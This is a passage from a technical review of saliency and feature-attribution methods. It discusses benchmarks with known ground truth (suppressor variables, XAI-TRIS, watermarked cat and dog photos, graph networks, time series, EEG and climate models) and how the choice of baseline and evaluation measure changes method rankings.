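The experiments covered ten methods, or 15 counting variants. With one relevant object, most methods averaged above 0.5 on both overlap and attribution share, except the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, and two gradient variants, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. With several relevant objects, no method reached an average overlap of 0.5. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT only just reached 0.5 on attribution share, while Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP dropped further. On images with both boxes and a letter, only one method, a version of LRP, put more than half of its attribution on the boxes whichever letter was present.

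The larger networks used for the harder rules may have contributed to the drop, but network size is unlikely to be the main cause because the same drop appeared with two standard networks, AlexNet and VGG16.

The choice of ground truth matters more. Under one of the conditional rules, the small box determines the label if the large box is present, and the letter determines it otherwise. Thirteen of the 15 methods did worst on images with the large box and the letter B but no small box. The ground truth for these images is the large box alone, since changing the letter has no effect while that box is present. But the letter would matter if the large box were removed, so a method that averages over different removals can reasonably attribute something to the letter. Suppose the network outputs 0 for this image, 0 for the large box alone, 1 for the letter alone and ½ for an empty image. The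 Shapley values are then −¾ for the large box and ¼ for the letter. These values would justify giving the letter a quarter of the attribution, but most methods gave it more than they gave the large box.

These errors would be hard for a user to notice. Integrated Gradients, one of the best methods in the test, highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so a user couldn't tell from its maps which rule the network had learned. The methods did worse when the backgrounds were photographs of baseball stadiums. Every method then scored far below 0.5 on its worst kinds of image, even when only one object was relevant.

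### A feature that only cancels noise

A background can also be useful to a model without containing any evidence for the label. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, start from a case with two features:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta.$$

Here $z$ is the label, either 1 or −1, and $\eta$ is noise independent of it. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the sign of $x_1$ alone gives the right label 69% of the time, and $x_2$ alone does no better than chance. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z$ exactly, so $x_2$ is a suppressor variable.

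The model is linear, so input times gradient, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all give the same scores when the baseline is zero. The table shows these scores for two inputs with the same label.

| Label $z$ | Noise $\eta$ | Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Output | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (3, 2) | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 1 | −2 | (−1, −2) | 1 | −1 | 2 |

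For the second input, the suppressor looks like the only evidence for the label. A reader who knew nothing about the data would probably conclude, wrongly, that high or low values of $x_2$ go with one of the classes.

The suppressor can even have a larger weight than the informative feature. In the more general model that Wilming and colleagues analyse, the noise in the two features has correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

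$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}.$$

With $c = 0.9$, $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 0.5$, the suppressor's weight is 3.6 times as large as the informative feature's.

The suppressor also scores as important in tests that delete or shuffle features. In the two-feature example, the model's mean squared error rises from 0 to 4 if $x_2$ is deleted, and to 8 if its values are shuffled between cases. A method that gave $x_2$ a score of zero would therefore do badly on such tests.

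### Is a score for a suppressor an error?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, propose that a feature should receive a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the label. They argue that people use attributions to check models and data, make discoveries, and decide what to change in the world. A non-zero score for a suppressor, which has no such association, can mislead them in all of these uses.

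If a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, a good model may still use age to correct for how blood pressure normally varies with it. A doctor who sees a high score for age might reject a sound model, and a researcher might look for a link between age and the disease that doesn't exist. An auditor could make a similar mistake with a protected attribute such as race, because the model may be using it only to remove its influence from other features.

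The argument for giving the suppressor a non-zero score is that the model does use it. Without $x_2$, accuracy in the example falls from 100% to 69%. If $x_2$ alone changes from 2 to 0 in the first row of the table, the output rises from 1 to 3. The sensitivity axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed for Integrated Gradients requires a non-zero score in this situation. A score of zero could also hide the risk that the model will start making mistakes if the sensor that measures $x_2$ fails, or if new data no longer have the same noise in both features.

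The two sides have different changes in mind. If the noise rises from 2 to 3, both features rise by 1 and the output stays at 1. Haufe and colleagues use a similar example to question whether the model "uses" the feature at all. But if someone edits only $x_2$, the output changes. Someone interested in the disease usually cares about changes in the world, while an engineer testing the software may care about changes to one input.

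*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the target. If faithfulness means matching what the model uses, a non-zero score for a suppressor is correct. It becomes an error when a reader takes it as evidence about the label or a developer advertises the method for that purpose.

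Association with the label is also too narrow to be a general test of importance. In an XOR task where 0 and 1 are equally common, neither feature alone is related to the label, so a strict test of single features would rule out both, as it does a suppressor. The test works better in linear problems. An older method called Pattern scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which gives 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ in the two-feature example. Reporting this score next to an ordinary attribution would let the user see both that the model relies on $x_2$ and that $x_2$ has no linear relation to the model's predictions.

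### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built the *XAI-TRIS* benchmark on the view that a saliency method is wrong to assign importance to suppressors. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and contains one or two four-block shapes, like Tetris pieces. The benchmark has four scenarios, with 40,000 images for each combination of scenario and background. The researchers adjusted the signal strength, $\alpha$, until models could reach at least 80% accuracy.

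| Scenario | What determines the class | $\alpha$, white noise | $\alpha$, smooth noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIN | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| MULT | The same shapes, but multiplying the background | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| RIGID | A T or an L in any position, rotated by quarter turns | 0.575 | 0.375 |
| XOR | Both shapes in fixed positions, with the same sign or opposite signs | 0.1 | 0.1 |

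Background pixels are independent of each other in white noise, but neighbouring pixels have similar values in smooth noise. With smooth noise, a model can therefore estimate the background under a shape from the surrounding pixels, called suppressors, and subtract it. Models seem to do this. In the LIN scenario, all three types of model were right at least 99.9% of the time with smooth noise, even though the signal was weaker, compared with about 88% to 90% with white noise. A third set of backgrounds came from ImageNet photographs.

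The study tested sixteen methods on a logistic regression (for the linear scenario only), a fully connected network and a convolutional network. It measured the share of attribution that falls on the shapes. It also measured the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to move the attribution onto the shapes, so attribution that lands near a shape is penalized less than attribution far from one. For comparison, the researchers scored four maps that don't depend on the model: random values, the image itself, and the outputs of two standard edge detectors, the Sobel and Laplace filters.

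No method was best overall. In the linear scenario, the methods performed about equally well on all three types of model. PatternNet and PatternAttribution use the training data to separate signal from noise in each unit of a network. They were strong in the linear scenario and came first in the XOR scenario, but they did worse when the shapes moved. Smooth noise usually lowered the scores, as Clark and colleagues had expected because of the suppressors. With smooth noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly every saliency method in the RIGID and XOR scenarios.

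The shapes were easy for the filter to find because they have sharp edges and the smooth background has none. An edge detector can locate them without any information about the model. The result still reflects poorly on the saliency methods, which had access to both the image and the model.

The strong result for the two Pattern methods in the XOR scenario also calls for caution, because the ground truth is the same set of pixels in every image. Both shapes are always present in the same places, so a fixed mask of them would score almost perfectly without using a model or an image. The same is true of LIN and MULT, where the ground truth includes both positions because the absence of one shape is as informative as the presence of the other. RIGID is the only scenario that tests whether a method can find the evidence in a particular image.

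Comparisons between scenarios are less reliable than comparisons within them. The signal in RIGID with white noise is about 19 times as strong as in LIN, so the scenarios differ in how visible the shapes are as well as in how the signal works. Clark and colleagues advise caution about the RIGID results for this reason. The methods also ran mostly with default settings. LIME produced no meaningful maps on these 4,096-pixel images but did better on earlier images of 64 pixels (8 by 8), possibly because a number of samples that is adequate for the smaller images is far too small for the larger ones.

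The type of network also mattered, as it had in FunnyBirds. The maps were better for the convolutional network when the shapes moved, and relatively better for the fully connected network when the shapes stayed in place.

### Watermarks and bright pixels

XAI-TRIS suggests that suppressors mislead saliency methods, but a later experiment points to a simpler cause. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to tell 4,800 photos of cats from 4,800 of dogs. One version of the training data had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos, a balanced version had it on half of each, and a third had no watermark. The table shows how well each network separated the two classes, measured by the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

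| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with balanced watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The network in the first row had clearly learned to use the watermark as a sign of a dog, and it did worse when that clue became unreliable. If an attribution reflects what a network has learned, it should give the watermark a much higher score for this network than for the one with balanced training.

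All five methods in the test, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP, gave pixels in the watermarked area about twice the average attribution when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. This held for all three kinds of training. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these scores, while whether it had been a clue to the class or balanced across classes in training explained only 2% to 3%. A user who saw the watermark highlighted could hardly tell a network that relied on it from one that did not. Adebayo and colleagues had found the same problem with the hospital tag on X-rays.

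Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect how conspicuous a feature is, largely independently of the model. The evidence for the first part, that the maps mainly reflect conspicuousness, is strong. They repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 0 stood for the brightest pixels and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate, but Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and one version of LRP generally gave the watermark less attribution instead of more. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave it more.

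This reversal largely follows from the formula for Integrated Gradients, which multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, that distance might be 0.9 for a bright pixel before the inversion and 0.1 after it. A user can test for this by inverting the colours or changing the baseline. A large change in the map is a reason to distrust it.

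The claim that the maps are largely independent of the model is less secure. The accuracy of the network trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to between 0.85 and 0.87 when watermarks were added, so the watermark affected its predictions and deserved some attribution. The balanced network may have used the watermark as a suppressor, subtracting its effect from the image of the animal underneath. The researchers also dropped the signs of the scores, which might have shown whether the watermark counted consistently towards "dog". Comparing the watermark's attribution with the change in each network's output when the watermark is added would show how much of the attribution was faithful.

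A second experiment, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, changed the brightness of whole images. Four of the five methods gave more attribution to lightness in brighter images, whether or not brightness had been a clue in training. Deconvolution alone behaved as desired. Its scores for lightness rose only in networks that had learned to use lightness, and they rose for darkened images as well as brightened ones. But deconvolution failed to separate the networks in the watermark test and was among the weakest methods in SMERF, so this result is not a good reason to prefer it.

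### A method built to ignore suppressors

Newer methods close part of the gap. PatternLocal, from Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extends the Pattern method to nonlinear models. It begins with a local linear fit, such as LIME's, with weights $w$. It then takes real examples from the training data, gives more weight to those close to the input, and calculates the fit's output $\tilde y = w^\top x$ for each. The score of feature $j$ is

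$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable when there are few examples. A suppressor affects $\tilde y$ only by cancelling noise, so ideally its covariance with $\tilde y$ is zero.

The paper illustrates this with an XOR-like task in which the label depends on whether two independent signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, have the same sign. The model receives $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where $d$ is noise, and computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. At $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 2$, the gradient is (2, 1, −1), so the suppressor $x_3$ gets a score of the same magnitude as $x_2$. PatternLocal's scores are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 0.

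The exact zero depends on using the covariances of the whole dataset, and giving nearby examples more weight changes those covariances. If $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ all have a variance of 1 and the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio becomes 11 : 7 : −2, so the suppressor's score is much smaller than before but not zero. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the scores approach the original gradient. Explaining one prediction more closely therefore means removing suppressors less completely.

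On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal did significantly better than all other methods in the XOR and RIGID scenarios, except when the shapes moved over smooth noise. There it still beat the other saliency methods but did no better than the edge detectors, and sometimes did worse. The edge detectors lost their advantage on brain scans with artificial lesions, whose edges are less distinct. In the example scans, PatternLocal's maps matched the lesions better than LIME's did.

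These results probably overstate how well PatternLocal would work in practice. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings to minimise its distance from the ground truth on a separate set of images. This makes the comparison fair, but a hospital would have no ground truth to tune on. The method also needs training examples that resemble the input and align with it, which is plausible for brain scans but not for holiday photographs. The benchmark counts any score for a suppressor as an error, so a user who wants to know everything the model depends on would have to judge PatternLocal by a different standard.

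### Small objects and class activation maps

Class activation maps, such as Grad-CAM, have trouble with small objects because their grids are coarse. For an image 224 pixels wide, the last grid in a typical network may be 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. An earlier layer may have a 56 by 56 grid, with cells of 4 by 4 pixels, but its maps are noisier and less specific to the class.

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, built a test with small objects by placing circles, squares and triangles, either filled or in outline, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes had the same distribution of backgrounds, so the background gave no clue to the class, and four networks reached about 99% accuracy on new scenes. The researchers therefore treat any attribution on the background as an error. But a network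 could still use nearby pixels to judge a shape's contrast, so the dispute over suppressors applies here too.

They used these images to rank the scores used to evaluate maps, not the saliency methods themselves. They produced maps for the four networks with ten methods, then checked how well each score correlated with a map's similarity to the true shape. Average Drop, a widely used score, had the weakest correlation. It compares the network's confidence before and after hiding the pixels the map marks as less important, so a map that marks the whole image as important scores perfectly. Their own score, ARCC, had the strongest. It combines a test that removes pixels in order of importance with a measure of the map's stability and a penalty for marking too much of the image.

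To sharpen the maps, RefineCAM multiplies the map from an early layer by the maps from all the selected later layers. A pixel with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 keeps a value of about 0.65, while one with 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 drops to about 0.02. Fine detail survives only where the deeper layers also have high scores, and an object that scores zero in any layer's map is lost.

On ImageNet photographs, RefineCAM raised the ARCC score of GradCAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, from 0.47 to 0.65 for one network but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 for another. Even the gains are hard to interpret, because multiplication makes maps sparser and sparser maps score higher on ARCC. In an example from Domeniconi and colleagues, spreading out a map without changing the order of its pixels reduced ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63. Sharpening a map could likewise raise the score without locating the evidence any better. The *Where's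 Waldo?* images would allow a more direct test, since their true shapes are known and could be compared with the maps before and after refinement.

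## Does the ranking change for graphs, time series and scientific data?

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as a network of interacting proteins. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours, then combines all the nodes into one prediction. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues, 2026) uses small artificial graphs to test whether the best saliency method depends on how the signal is spread over the nodes. The ranking changed on only one of the two main measures.

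### One node, a hub, a pathway and a cascade

Each node has one number representing a gene's activity. The label depends on whether a score is positive or negative, and the score differs between four scenarios.

| Scenario | Nodes in the graph | Score that determines the label |
|---|---|---|
| Needle | 8 | The value of one node |
| Hub | 10 | 0.5 times the hub's value plus 1.2 times the sum of its neighbours' values |
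| Pathway | 12 | The average of five connected nodes |
| Cascade | 12 | A weighted sum of five nodes in a chain, with weights rising from 0.5 to 1.5 |

All four scores are weighted sums, so the scenarios differ in how widely the signal is spread but not in whether features interact. Higgins and colleagues trained the same kind of network on each scenario, and it classified every test graph correctly. They compared the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP and GNNExplainer, which learns a mask that hides as much of the graph as possible while keeping the prediction. The first number in each cell below is the fraction of 20 test graphs on which the top-scoring node was a true signal node. The second is the average share of attribution on the true signal nodes.

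| Method | Needle | Hub | Pathway | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00; 0.27 | 1.00; 0.77 | 0.70; 0.46 | 0.90; 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70; 0.65 | 1.00; 0.93 | 1.00; 0.73 | 1.00; 0.78 |
| LRP | 0.70; 0.65 | 1.00; 0.92 | 0.80; 0.72 | 1.00; 0.77 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90; 0.17 | 1.00; 0.68 | 1.00; 0.50 | 0.95; 0.48 |

Higgins and colleagues conclude that the gradient suits single drivers, while Integrated Gradients and LRP suit distributed signals. They judge the needle scenario by the top-scoring node and the other scenarios mostly by the share of attribution. Integrated Gradients and LRP lead in all four scenarios, including the needle, when judged only by share. When judged only by the top node, the gradient beats Integrated Gradients on the needle and loses to it on the pathway, by six graphs out of 20 each time. The ranking does reverse here, but the sample is small.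 A separate comparison of LRP rules is another reason for caution, because its needle network was only 80% accurate and the same version of LRP put the true node first on 27% of graphs instead of 70%.

The gradient can be the best method for finding the true node and still give it a small share of the attribution. Suppose a linear network has a weight of 1 on the true node and 0.3 on each of the other seven. The gradient always ranks the true node first, but gives it only 1/3.1, or 32%, of the attribution. Integrated Gradients also multiplies each weight by the node's value. If the true node has a value of 2 and the others have 0.2, the true node gets 83%. But if the true node has a value of 0.1 and another node has 0.5, their scores are 0.1 and 0.15, and the wrong node ranks first.

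The network in the study applies the same weights at every node and averages the results, so it can distinguish the needle only by its connections. Some of the attribution to other nodes that counts as misplaced may therefore be faithful to the network.

In the pathway scenario, the gradient puts 0.46 of its attribution on the five true nodes, barely more than the 0.42 they would get if attribution were spread evenly over all 12. The network may be about equally sensitive to every node and still classify correctly, because the true nodes have much larger values than the background. Integrated Gradients and LRP take those values into account. GNNExplainer can miss true nodes because two or three active ones may be enough to preserve the prediction.

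A map that ignored the network could also do well here. In the hub scenario, the hub's value is about 0.8 and its neighbours' values are all about 2 or all about −2, while the background noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the hub has four neighbours, scoring each node by the size of its input value would put about 88% of the attribution on the true nodes, compared with 93% for Integrated Gradients. The same doubt applies to the bright watermark on the cat and dog photographs.

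*Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) varies the shape of the important group of nodes and how often linked nodes share a class. It reports that a version of Integrated Gradients adapted to graphs identified the important nodes more accurately than other versions on four synthetic datasets, although its maps were slightly less sparse. The comparison covers only variants of Integrated Gradients, so it is little help in choosing between different kinds of method.

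### Breast cancer and a consensus score

Higgins and colleagues also trained a network to tell breast tumours from normal tissue, using gene activity in 1,222 samples and a map of protein interactions. They examined the attribution around TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC, four genes known to matter in breast cancer. For Integrated Gradients, the average score in these genes' neighbourhoods was 4.4 to 11.2 times the average elsewhere, compared with 2.0 to 2.8 times for the gradient.

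The order reverses for the area under the ROC curve, which here measures how often a gene in the neighbourhood outscores one outside it. The gradient scored 0.56 to 0.60 and Integrated Gradients 0.26 to 0.29, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. The high averages for Integrated Gradients must therefore come from a few genes with very large scores, while most genes in the neighbourhood score low. Neither result establishes which method is more faithful, because the network may recognise tumours by genes outside the neighbourhood.

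Integrated Gradients and LRP gave the four genes a score of zero and their neighbours high scores. Higgins and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign of how disease affects the protein network, but missing measurements could have produced it. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients must give zero to any gene whose recorded value is zero, and the gradient gave at least two of the four genes clearly non-zero scores.

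To combine the methods, the researchers converted each method's scores to percentile ranks and averaged them, with weights of 1 for Integrated Gradients, 1 for the gradient and 0.5 for LRP. They then scored each protein by the attribution around it:

$$\text{hub score} = \frac{\text{mean at one link} + \text{mean at two links}}{2 \times \text{mean at three or more links}}.$$

A tuned version weighted Integrated Gradients at 0.69 and the gradient at 0.31, and dropped the other two methods. The table shows each gene's resulting rank among about 11,000 proteins.

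| Gene | Integrated Gradients | Consensus | Tuned consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP53 | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| BRCA1 | 900 | 149 | 72 |
| ESR1 | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| MYC | 27 | 151 | 54 |

The consensus helps with two genes and hurts with the other two. Its advantage is that no gene ranks very low. Higgins and colleagues chose the first set of weights after seeing how the methods performed on these four genes, so the results probably overstate how well a consensus would find unknown genes.

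### Time series: the right moment but the wrong feature

A time series with several measurements is harder to explain because a saliency method has to find both which measurement mattered and when. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), using 70 synthetic datasets, each with 50 features over 50 time steps. They added a constant to a block of cells for one class and subtracted it for the other. They ran ten saliency methods on recurrent networks, temporal convolutional networks and transformers that were more than 95% accurate.

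The saliency methods often found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every feature within them. The type of network affected the results more than the method did, and no method was clearly better than the rest. When an ordinary image network was given the same data as a picture, its maps separated the informative features from the others, probably because it combines only neighbouring cells at first, whereas a temporal network mixes all the features of a time step in its first layer.

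Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, can be added to any method. It masks one time step, recomputes the map and records the total change. For the time steps with the largest changes, it then does the same with each feature. The final score is the product

$$s_{i,t} = \Delta_t^{\text{time}} \times \Delta_{i,t}^{\text{feature}}.$$

A feature therefore scores highly only if it matters at a time step that also matters. Ismail and colleagues found that this rescaling improved the maps substantially. However, when *XTSC-Bench* (Höllig, Thoma and Grimm, 2023) later applied it to several methods on 120 similar datasets, the plain versions were slightly better at ranking the true cells highest. In series with one feature, rescaling increased the share of attribution on those cells for the gradient method but reduced it for GradientSHAP. Rescaling made the maps somewhat simpler but not reliably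 more accurate.

The shape of the signal also matters. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) hid a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend at a random place in noise. The two classes differed in the signal's height or length. On seven of eight datasets, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion together located the signal better in the class where it was higher or longer. The exception was the dataset where the raised level differed in length, in which attributions for the longer signal were close to random.

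The methods may not be the cause of this difference between classes. A network can recognise the weaker class by the absence of a strong signal anywhere in the series, so it may not use the weak signal that the ground truth marks. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software for generating such data and scoring the maps. Its series are also sums of a background and a localised signal, so they do not test interactions between separate moments.

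### Newer methods on synthetic series

*SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) kept the type of network fixed and varied the characteristic pattern, or motif, that determines the class. Its four datasets are an "E" and an "H" version of each of two designs, MCC and MTC. The motif is as high as the rest of the series in the E version and higher in the H version. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when the top-scoring time steps belong to the motif. CoRTX learns to explain by comparing altered copies of the input, and TimeX trains a second model to imitate the original.

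| Method | MCC-E | MCC-H | MTC-E | MTC-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| CoRTX | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| TimeX | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

CoRTX beats TimeX on both MCC datasets and loses to it on both MTC datasets. The gaps are several times the reported variation, so the reversal is fairly good evidence that the ranking depends on the signal even when the network type and measure are the same.

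The researchers' own method, ShapeX, came first on all four datasets by this measure, scoring 0.64 on MCC-E and 0.81 on MCC-H. It learns typical short patterns, divides the series into segments that match them, and computes a Shapley value for each segment. This suits data built around such patterns, but it may work much less well when the signal is spread over the whole series.

*Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for TimePNS, which favours parts of the series whose removal would change the prediction. TimePNS had the largest area under the precision–recall curve on three synthetic datasets with different kinds of signal. But on one of them, TimeX++, a successor to TimeX, had higher precision than TimePNS (0.81 against 0.76), and TimeX had higher recall (0.90 against 0.80). The choice of method might therefore depend on whether the user is more concerned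 about missing important parts of the series or about false alarms.

In both studies, the developers' own method scored best on the main measure in every scenario, but the ranking of the other methods changed. An independent comparison of ShapeX and TimePNS on the same data would be stronger evidence for a single default. The earlier test on bird outlines included neither method.

### Brain signals: when, at what frequency and where

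An electroencephalogram (EEG) records electrical activity at many points on the scalp. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, simulated one-second recordings from 62 channels and ran twelve methods on convolutional networks. In one scenario the classes differed mainly in the timing of a wave, in another they differed in frequency, and in the third in where on the scalp the signal was strongest.

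DeepLIFT was the most accurate for timing and frequency, closely followed by LRP and input times gradient. Grad-CAM was among the worst for both, but it and a related method, ScoreCAM, were the most accurate for location.

The design of the network explains much of this. The network halves the length of the recording four times before the layer that combines the channels, so one step in the map stands for at least 16 original samples, or 64 milliseconds. One of the simulated waves was only about 50 milliseconds wide. The channels stay separate until that layer, so Grad-CAM can still distinguish locations. It would lose this ability in a network that combines the channels in an early layer, as many EEG networks do.

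The measure also changed between scenarios. For timing and frequency, the researchers used the share of attribution in the correct region. For location, they used cosine similarity, because the skull and scalp spread the signal to every channel. Cosine similarity favours smooth maps. Even a map with equal scores for all channels could do reasonably well if the true signal were broad enough.

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal also checked whether each method's maps changed when they randomised the network's weights or trained it on random labels. ScoreCAM's maps stayed similar, so its high score for location is weak evidence that it explains the network. The plain gradient, the most common method in the EEG studies they reviewed, had the same problem. DeepLIFT, LRP, input times gradient and Grad-CAM passed more convincingly. The researchers recommend DeepLIFT or LRP in general, and Grad-CAM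 for location if the signal is clear. Their results support one good default with an exception, but the twelve methods they tested did not include Integrated Gradients.

### Climate data with a known sum

Many scientific models predict a quantity instead of a class. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million maps of sea-surface temperature, each with 458 grid cells. The values are deviations from the seasonal average. The quantity to predict is a sum of one nonlinear function per cell:

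$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458}), \qquad C_i(0) = 0.$$

With a baseline of zero, the contribution of cell $i$ is exactly $C_i(x_i)$. Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and a basic form of LRP each had an average correlation of about 0.8 with this ground truth. The average correlation was almost zero for the gradient and SmoothGrad.

The near-zero result would occur even with a linear rule, because these two methods measure a rate of change, not a contribution. If a cell has a weight of 2, its gradient is always 2, but its contribution is 2 when the cell is one degree warmer than average and −2 when it is one degree cooler. Cells are cooler than average as often as they are warmer, so the gradient and the contribution have opposite signs about half the time.

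Integrated Gradients and occlusion would both return $C_i(x_i)$ exactly if applied to the rule itself, so most of the gap between 0.8 and 1 must come from the network. The network still explained 99% of the variation in the target. Temperatures in neighbouring cells rise and fall together, so it can probably assign one cell's effect to its neighbour with little loss of accuracy.

A different method came first when the same researchers tested a convolutional network. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) used the task, described earlier, of judging whether circular or square frames cover more area. Composite LRP, which uses one rule in the convolutional layers and another in the later ones, had a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9 with the ground truth. Integrated Gradients, input times gradient and DeepSHAP reached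 0.5 to 0.6. A version of LRP that counts only positive inputs to each unit reached only 0.1 to 0.2, because it gave circles and squares the same sign.

Composite LRP avoids much of the noise in the gradients while keeping the signs. But the ground truth gives all pixels in a frame equal importance, which rewards smooth maps even if the network relies mainly on the edges.

### The baseline can matter more than the method

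The same study also shows how the choice of zero affects a map. Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network so that its outputs stayed the same. The pixels inside the frames went from 1 to 0, and input times gradient then gave them no attribution. Integrated Gradients failed in the same way when its baseline stayed at zero. Moving that baseline to −1 restores its original map, but input times gradient has no baseline, so it can't be corrected this way.

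For a temperature prediction, the right baseline depends on the question. For example, a model might average the temperatures of two regions, where the tropics have warmed from 25.5°C to 26°C and a northern region from 2°C to 4°C. With a baseline of 0°C, the tropics contribute 13°C and the northern region 2°C. With the past temperatures as the baseline, they contribute 0.25°C and 1°C. The ranking reverses even though the model is linear and every complete method gives the same scores for a given baseline.

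In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) found the same effect in a neural network that estimates the global average temperature from a map of one year in a climate simulation. The network is meant to ignore natural fluctuations. For the simulated year 2022, it predicted 15.4°C, and the researchers explained this prediction with four baselines.

| Baseline | Prediction for the baseline | Difference to explain | Regions with the most attribution |
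|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | 15.4°C | Mostly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, north Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, north Pacific |

Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP gave almost identical maps when they used the same baseline, but changing the baseline changed the maps greatly. Someone who used a 0°C baseline for one method and the 1850–1880 average for the other would wrongly conclude that the methods disagreed. The network is small and close to linear, so the methods might agree less on a more complex one.

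Zero is the most common baseline but the least useful here. It compares the input with an Earth at freezing point everywhere, a comparison few climate scientists need. It also relies on the network's output for an all-zero map, which is unlike any map in its training data.

### When the equations are known

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used a separate ground truth for each of three types of saliency method, so that each method could be compared with the quantity it is meant to measure. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that are a standard example of chaos, and derived the ground truths from those equations. One is for the gradient, another is for methods with a built-in baseline, such as input times gradient and LRP, and the third is for methods whose baseline the user chooses, such as Integrated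 Gradients and SHAP.

The network explained 99.99% of the variation in new data, but its sensitivities and attributions could differ most from the physical references where its forecasts were best. This gap may come from what the network learned rather than from the saliency method. One possible reason is that the system's states lie close to a thin, butterfly-shaped surface. The training data contain almost no states away from that surface, so the network can forecast well without learning how the system would respond if one variable moved off it.

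## Do rankings hold on real data and under other measures?

Real photographs and medical scans rarely come with an equation that gives the correct attribution, so researchers change the input according to a saliency map and record how the model responds. The resulting ranking of saliency methods depends partly on how they change the input.

### Scoring attributions without a known answer

The deletion test removes features in order of their scores, highest first. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, define its score as the average output over the first $L$ removals:

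$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x \text{ without its top } k \text{ features}).$$

A low score is good because the output should fall quickly if the top features matter. A high score is good in the reversed version, which removes the lowest-scoring features first, and in the insertion test described earlier.

A removed pixel must be replaced with some value, and the choice of value can determine which attribution ranks higher. For example, the model $f = 3a + b$ outputs 2.5 at $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$. The table shows the output after one and two removals, followed by the average.

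| Feature removed first | Fill-in value 0 | Fill-in value 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1, 0 (average 0.5) | 2.5, 2 (average 2.25) |
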